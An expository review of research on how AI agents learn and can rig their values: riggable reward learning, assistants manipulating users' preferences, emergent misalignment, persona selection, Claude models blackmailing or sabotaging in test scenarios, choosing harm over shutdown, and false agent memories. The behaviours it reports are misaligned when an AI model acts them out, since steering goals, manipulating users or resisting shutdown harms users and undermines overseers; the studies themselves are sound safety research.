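In the simplest version, the agent judges its future actions by its present, divided values, which give half a point to each cake or death. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half, which is worth 1 on average. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. This mistake is easy to fix by having the agent judge each action by the values it will hold when it acts. Asking is then worth 2, so the agent asks.

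A subtler problem remains if the agent has worked out that the programmers would say "cake". Asking would leave it with one cake, worth 1, while staying officially undecided lets it cause three deaths and count them as worth 1.5 in total, so it avoids asking. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have had an incentive to ask.

Armstrong proposes to prevent this with a condition he calls *conservation of expected ethics*, under which no action may change the average probability that the agent expects to give to any set of values. This is the counterpart of the rule that a correct reasoner's expected posterior equals her prior, but designers have to build it into the agent.

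Even an agent that meets this condition may avoid learning about its values. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right thing to make. It will soon find out which of them it can make three of, and it can make only one of the other. Without advice it will make whichever is easier, for an average score of 1.5. Someone then offers to tell it that the right choice is the harder one. This advice satisfies the condition, because until the agent learns which is harder, cake and death each keep an average probability of one half. But the agent would then have to make the harder one and score only 1, so it would rather not listen. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any other fact the agent might learn. He grants that nobody knows how to build such an agent and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

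His alternative is to pay the agent for its losses. When its reward function changes from $u$ to $v$, its score becomes

$$v-E(v)+E(u)$$

where $E(v)$ is what it expects to score after the change and $E(u)$ is what it would have expected without one. An agent that expects 2 from pursuing B and is about to switch to A, from which it expects 10, has 10 subtracted and 2 added. It expects 2 whether or not the switch happens, so it has no reason to cause or prevent it. But such an agent doesn't care about its future values until it has them. Just before the switch, it would destroy everything it needed for A in exchange for a tiny gain in B.

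### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give general definitions. Let $h$ be everything that the agent does and observes, $\pi$ its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and $P(R\mid h)$ the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after $h$. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function it leads to,

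$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy. In the example above, the honest test leads to an equal mixture of A and B and the leading question leads to pure A, so the process is riggable.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, $\mu$, and the agent's experience only helps it find out what those facts are:

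$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be open to influence. Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent she asks tells her:

| What the child expects | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| Her parents agree, but she doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
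| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable, but she can influence it |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the middle case, neither parent is more likely to send her into banking, but when they disagree, her career depends on whom she asked. This kind of influence can matter. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it is rewarded for losing. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses its goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

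Riggable processes can make an agent do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose banking is worth 10 by the banker's reward function, medicine is worth 1 by the doctor's, and asking the mother costs 1 point by both:

| | By the banker's reward function | By the doctor's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

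Asking her father is better by both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. But if the child asks him, she acquires the doctor's function and scores 1 on it, whereas if she asks her mother, she acquires the banker's and scores 9. So she asks her mother. The main theorem in *Pitfalls* is that a process is riggable if and only if some reassignment of reward functions to its outcomes would lead the agent to accept a sure loss by all of those functions, as the child does here.

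A second theorem states that every unriggable process is equivalent on average to an uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the equivalent process learns strange mixtures of reward functions when the parents answer independently. If both parents would say "banker", for example, the child's goal is one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's.

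Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on the parents example in a small grid world. In one version, both parents were certain to say "doctor", but the agent never asked them. Until it asked, it could count half the value of the banker's money, so it went straight to the money. It scored 4.9 points by its own count and −0.1 by the doctor's reward function.

Their remedy is to tie the reward function to something the agent can't affect. An agent that must maximise whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the instructions itself. If it must instead maximise what someone *would have* written if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. Likewise, the child could adopt whatever her mother would have said if asked.

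This protection requires designers to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. So designers who want to correct their mistakes as they find them have to accept some risk that the agent will influence the corrections.

### Changing the person

An assistant could also get an easier goal by changing what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change in response to the assistant's actions. In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first time is worth −100 by his existing preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later time is worth 100. If the assistant maximizes the sum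 of Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step, and plans more than two steps ahead, it will convert him.

Holding the assistant to Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he was a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learned his preferences, it will keep him one, and win him back if he starts to have doubts. This approach doesn't even reliably protect the original preferences. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing and keep encouraging him after he comes to hate it. Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem either, since clickbait wins attention immediately and loses trust later.

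Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the assistant too cautious. The strictest allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that condition.

Ordinary training can reward a language model for influencing its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on approval from simulated users. Some of these users were considering something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward this,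 even when they were only 2% of the total, while treating the others properly. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how many real people would respond this way.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that assistants can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so designers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose limiting, among other things, how far people would reject the assistant's conduct when they look back on it. That limit wouldn't protect Bob, who approves of what happened to him, so it would have to be combined with others, such as limits on manipulation. They also note that choosing changes people's preferences most when those preferences are weak or uncertain. An assistant would therefore have the most influence over someone like Ana. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the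 question from single users to whole populations.

Designers may also deliberately influence people to make them easier to learn from. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained participants to state preferences in the form that a learning algorithm assumed, and the algorithm then learned more accurate reward functions. The aim was to change how people expressed their values, not the values themselves. But if someone infers her values from her own answers, it might be hard to change how she answers without also changing what she values.

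### How far the parallel with Ana goes

The assistant learns from someone else's behaviour, while Ana learns from her own. Her values can affect her choice of gift in ways she doesn't notice, so she may learn something new from the gift. The assistant chooses gifts using only what it already knows about her values, so it can't learn more about those values by reviewing its own record. It can also keep a complete log, so it needn't lose information as she does. An artificial agent would be more like Ana if it could learn about itself from its own behaviour, as may be true of a language model that forms beliefs about itself.

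But the assistant's actions can become part of Ana's record. Suppose it sends money to the youth club for a year, and she never objects because changing the arrangement is a nuisance. If it treats each month of silence as new evidence that she prefers the club, it is double counting. Ana made the same mistake when she gave because she thought she was generous and then took the gifts as proof of her generosity.

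Another difference is that Ana hopes to find that she is altruistic, whereas a riggable agent steers toward whichever values are easiest to satisfy. Those would often be selfish ones, since a selfish person can keep her money without losing anything she cares about. If Ana worked like a riggable agent, she might look for proof that she was selfish. When she throws away a charity's letter unread, to avoid learning something that would oblige her to pay, she comes closest to the agent that never asks its parents.

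The closest match is between the leading question and the $10 gift, which Ana takes at face value and which convinces her that she is altruistic whether or not she is. But Ana is breaking the rule on expected posteriors, and would have to change her mind if she noticed. A riggable agent may not be mistaken about anything, since it can know that the answer will always be "A" and still ask the question because it is designed so that its goals depend on the answer.

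An agent can also obey the rule and still change the values it is learning about. For example, an assistant can correctly predict that Bob will want conspiracy theories next week, even if he will want them only because it plans to show him some today.

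## Language models that draw conclusions about themselves from their behaviour

Suppose Ana's assistant is a language model, and she asks it whether it is careful with money. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. The model keeps no record of that training to look back on. If it says it is careful, that answer could have arisen in several ways.

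A language model may call itself careful because training changed its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that it both acts carefully and describes itself that way. Or it may have inferred that it is careful from its *context*, the text it is working from, which can include its own earlier answers. It may also have some access to its own internal states, an ability researchers call *introspection*.

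| | Where the information is | In a new conversation | Ana's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of weights | In the network itself | The change remains | Giving makes her more generous |
| Inference from context | In the text the model is reading | The conclusion is lost unless the text comes back | She reads her receipts |
| Introspection | In the network's activity as it answers | The ability remains | She notices her sympathy |

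### Describing a habit that nobody named

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour that never named it, and found that the models could then describe it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues reran three of the set-ups on openly available models. One model learned to take gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward instead of a smaller certain one. Another learned to write code with security flaws. A third learned a game in which it had to get an unsuspecting person to say "ring" or "spring" without using the word first.

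The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" They also tried to find the smallest change to a model that would produce accurate answers. A layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$. Their smallest form of training left $W$ alone and added one term in a single layer:

$$h=Wx+\alpha B(Ax)$$

Here $Ax$ is a single number and $\alpha$ is a constant, so training could only push the layer's output in one direction, $B$, by an amount that depended on the input. In a further test, they used the original model and added the same push, called a *steering vector*, every time. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the behaviour.

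| Behaviour | Training throughout the network | Training in one direction | Best steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Eliciting "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Eliciting "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The same change may make a model gamble and call itself a gambler. This is simpler than supposing that the model reviewed its conduct and drew a conclusion. It is hard to see how these models could have done that, since they had no examples of their conduct in front of them and a single change was enough to produce the self-description. Similarly, if one change in Ana's brain made her give more and call herself generous, her description would be accurate, but she wouldn't have inferred it from her gifts.

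The models also showed no sign of a general capacity for self-knowledge. The directions for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and a steering vector for one produced accurate descriptions of the other only 10–22% of the time. Some of the questions were also easy enough that a model might answer them correctly without representing anything about itself. For example, a push toward risk could make "risk" a more likely answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

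#### Knowing more than an observer

A better test of introspection compares a model with an observer that has the same evidence. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

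If these models were only inferring their behaviour as an observer would, as in Bem's theory, the observers should have predicted it equally well. The observers did worse, which suggests that a model can use information about itself that isn't in the record of its behaviour. But a model could do this by working out what it would answer and then describing that answer, without knowing its reasons. Similarly, the Ana who was unaware of her selfishness still predicted her gifts correctly.

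Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, cite newer experiments in which models reported some of the preferences behind their decisions with measurable accuracy. They don't think this alone establishes introspection, and they count a model's self-reports as useful evidence only when someone has independently checked their reliability.

### Bad code and bad character

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can change its behaviour generally. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered without comment by code that contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began claiming that AI should enslave humans and giving violent advice in reply to harmless questions.

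On a set of questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

The effect largely disappeared when the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. They suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as what it writes. Insecure code is weak evidence of malice when the user has asked for it, just as Ana's gift was weak evidence of altruism when her boss was collecting.

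However, the models didn't seem to acquire a single bad character that they showed everywhere. Betley and colleagues also trained models to continue number sequences. Another model had produced these sequences under instructions to be evil, and they often contained numbers such as 666. The trained models gave harmful answers most often when a question had the same format as the training examples. Models trained on insecure code likewise gave more harmful answers when they had to format their replies as code.

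Other researchers found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and that later training on a smaller number of harmless examples reduced it considerably.

### Training as evidence about a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation of why the requests matter. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model that learns to predict text has to predict how many kinds of people, fictional characters and other AI systems behave. In their account, further training selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence of what sort of character would give that reply to that request, and the Assistant becomes more like that character.

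The account applies to some odd results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German.

Bayes' rule shows how a request for flaws could matter. Suppose that one character in a thousand is malicious, and that when nobody asks for flaws, a malicious character adds them 80% of the time and a decent but fallible one 5% of the time. Each flawed answer then has a likelihood ratio of 16, and three independent examples raise the probability of malice from 0.1% to 80%. If the user does ask for flaws, and the malicious character supplies them 95% of the time and the decent one 90%, the ratio is about 1.06, and three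 examples raise the probability only to about 0.12%.

But this can't be a literal description of training. Even with a ratio of 1.06, about 200 independent examples would make malice 98% probable, and Betley and colleagues used 6,000. Either flawed code written on request is almost no evidence about character, or the examples don't count as separate pieces of evidence in training. The second seems reasonable, since all the examples came from one data set with one purpose. Ana's three receipts from a single standing order were only one piece of evidence for the same reason.

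A larger difference is that Ana's type is fixed, so she can wrongly conclude that she is generous. When the network concludes something about the Assistant, it then plays the Assistant accordingly, which makes the conclusion true. This is closer to the philosophical accounts in which people partly create their values than to the economists' models.

The Assistant can still be wrong about itself. One Claude model that ran a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie, a claim it can't have based on observing itself. Marks and colleagues think such claims arise because the network draws on human characters to predict how the Assistant would talk.

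Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains. The network might only simulate the Assistant, as a computer simulates a person in a game, or it might have goals of its own and play the Assistant to serve them. If it has such goals, even a long record of good conduct by the Assistant would be weak evidence of what they are.

#### Teaching the reasons

The persona account suggests that training should carry over best when it reveals a lot about character. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They studied fictional situations in which an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so, on average, after different kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

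| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users about dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples worked surprisingly well, given that the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model directly on such situations could improve its test score without improving its conduct elsewhere.

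They think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. This makes sense if training is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Many kinds of character would decline to blackmail an engineer, including one that suspected a test, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of which kind the Assistant is. Explaining the refusal narrows the possibilities. Ana's receipts have the same weakness, since they record what she did but not why.

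The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Claude wrote the answers in the advice examples, then rewrote them to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misconduct rate after training was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

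A model can also learn how to act from descriptions of itself and of characters like it, without drawing on its own behaviour. Ana might learn generosity in the same way if she grew up hearing that people in her family were generous. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In other experiments, gains of this kind lasted through later training.

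The effects of training can be narrow. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on situations like the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. If training had selected a character who behaves consistently, the good conduct should have carried over to those situations.

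### An essay about Putin

All of these training experiments changed the model's weights, but a model's attitudes can also shift within one conversation, while its weights stay the same. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, in which people who agree to argue for a view they don't hold often move toward it. In 150 conversations, GPT-4o wrote an essay for Vladimir Putin, against him, or about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it to set the essay aside and give its true opinion of Putin by rating him on four questions.

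The model's ratings were 2.2 standard deviations higher after a favourable essay than after the conversations about statistics, and 1.8 lower after a critical one. But having a favourable essay in the conversation could make further favourable text more likely, regardless of who wrote the essay or why.

So the researchers ran 900 more conversations and varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. In some, they ordered it to write a particular essay. In others, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table shows how far its ratings moved from those in the matching control conversations, in standard deviations of all the ratings.

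| | Ordered to write | Apparently free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable essay | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Critical essay | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The shift was about a third larger when GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. This difference remained after Lehr and colleagues adjusted for essay quality, as rated by another model. They concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they think this is probably a form of mimicry and don't suggest that GPT-4o is conscious.

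Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that any text in the context can influence a model, and that small changes in wording often have large effects. They repeated the first study three times, and in some conversations they supplied the essay themselves. The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essay, so an essay can affect a model's ratings even if the model doesn't treat it as its own act.

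Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between ordered and chosen essays, so their results don't explain the extra third. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they had claimed only mimicry, and that new data refute the criticism.

The effect of choice may not require dissonance or a self. A stranger who read the conversation and had to guess how the essay's writer would rate Putin should expect a higher rating if the writer chose to praise him than if someone ordered it. A model that predicts text well could make the same inference about the writer whose text it is continuing, in this case the Assistant. This would be inference from past behaviour of the kind Bem described, with the circumstances taken into account, and it could happen without discomfort. Researchers could test this explanation by having a second model read the conversation and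 predict the ratings. If its predictions showed the same extra third, the effect would require no special relation to oneself.

Not every model shifts its attitudes this way. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 play participants in three classic experiments. In one, the participant spends half an hour turning pegs and then accepts $5 to tell the next person that it was fun. Gemma 2's attitudes never changed when it simply played the part, but they did when the researchers made it work through a series of questions based on dissonance theory, on Bem's theory, or on a version of dissonance theory about threats to a person's view of herself.

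All three routines reproduced the human results, so the simulations can't show which theory is right about people. The researchers also had to adjust the scenes by hand until they worked. In early versions, every participant started the day in a café, which made some of them uncomfortable before the experiment began. The study shows that a model can infer its attitudes from its conduct if someone sets it up to do so, but not that it would do so unprompted.

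### Agents with a lasting memory

A model loses any conclusions it drew in an ordinary conversation when the conversation ends. Some agents built on language models keep notes from one task to the next and read them before acting, which gives them something like Ana's receipts. Many also start each task by reading a description of themselves.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested what happens when the notes and the description disagree. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, began with a description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called it concise and decisive. The agent then dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and decided which of these exchanges to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place. Another model scored the agent's answers to five difficult tasks,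 such as how to handle a suspicious payment:

| | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with its current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| New description and memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The new description had raised the score for decisiveness by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after Tallam restored the old description. Likewise, 94% of the drop in thoroughness remained. The agent's history outweighed its description. This resembles path dependence in people, except that the model's weights never changed, so deleting the memories should undo the effect.

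This was a small demonstration with one model, and it doesn't show that the agent drew a conclusion about its character. The memories recorded that users liked quick, confident answers, and the agent may simply have kept giving users what they liked. Tallam didn't test an agent that kept its original description throughout while dealing with the same users. If such an agent had become just as decisive, the temporary change of description would have made no difference.

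A self-description can still have large effects when no memories compete with it. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Douglas and colleagues point out that a model could identify with its weights, a single conversation, a character or a whole family of models. They put models in situations where an assistant had to choose between a harmful action and a shutdown that would end its work toward a goal. Changing the assistant's self-description affected its choices about as much as changing its goal did. In these experiments the self-image shaped the behaviour, as when Ana gives because she thinks of herself as generous. If the assistant then stored its actions and later read them as independent evidence of what it was like, it would be double counting.

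An agent's notes about its past could also be false. In the choice-blindness experiments, experimenters secretly swapped the photographs people had chosen, and people defended choices they had never made. Planting a false memory is far easier for anyone with access to an agent's files. Yoshizawa and Kanai argue that an invented history is part of an agent's self if the agent treats it as its own past and acts on it. That may be a reasonable way to define a self, but the invented history would still be poor evidence of how the agent behaved.

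None of these experiments tested self-signalling, but researchers could test it in an agent with a lasting memory. They could offer the agent the same choice twice, telling it once that it will read a record of its decision before later tasks and once that they will delete the record. If it behaved better only when it expected to read the record, it might be managing its self-image, but it might also be trying to look good to the researchers, who could read the record too.
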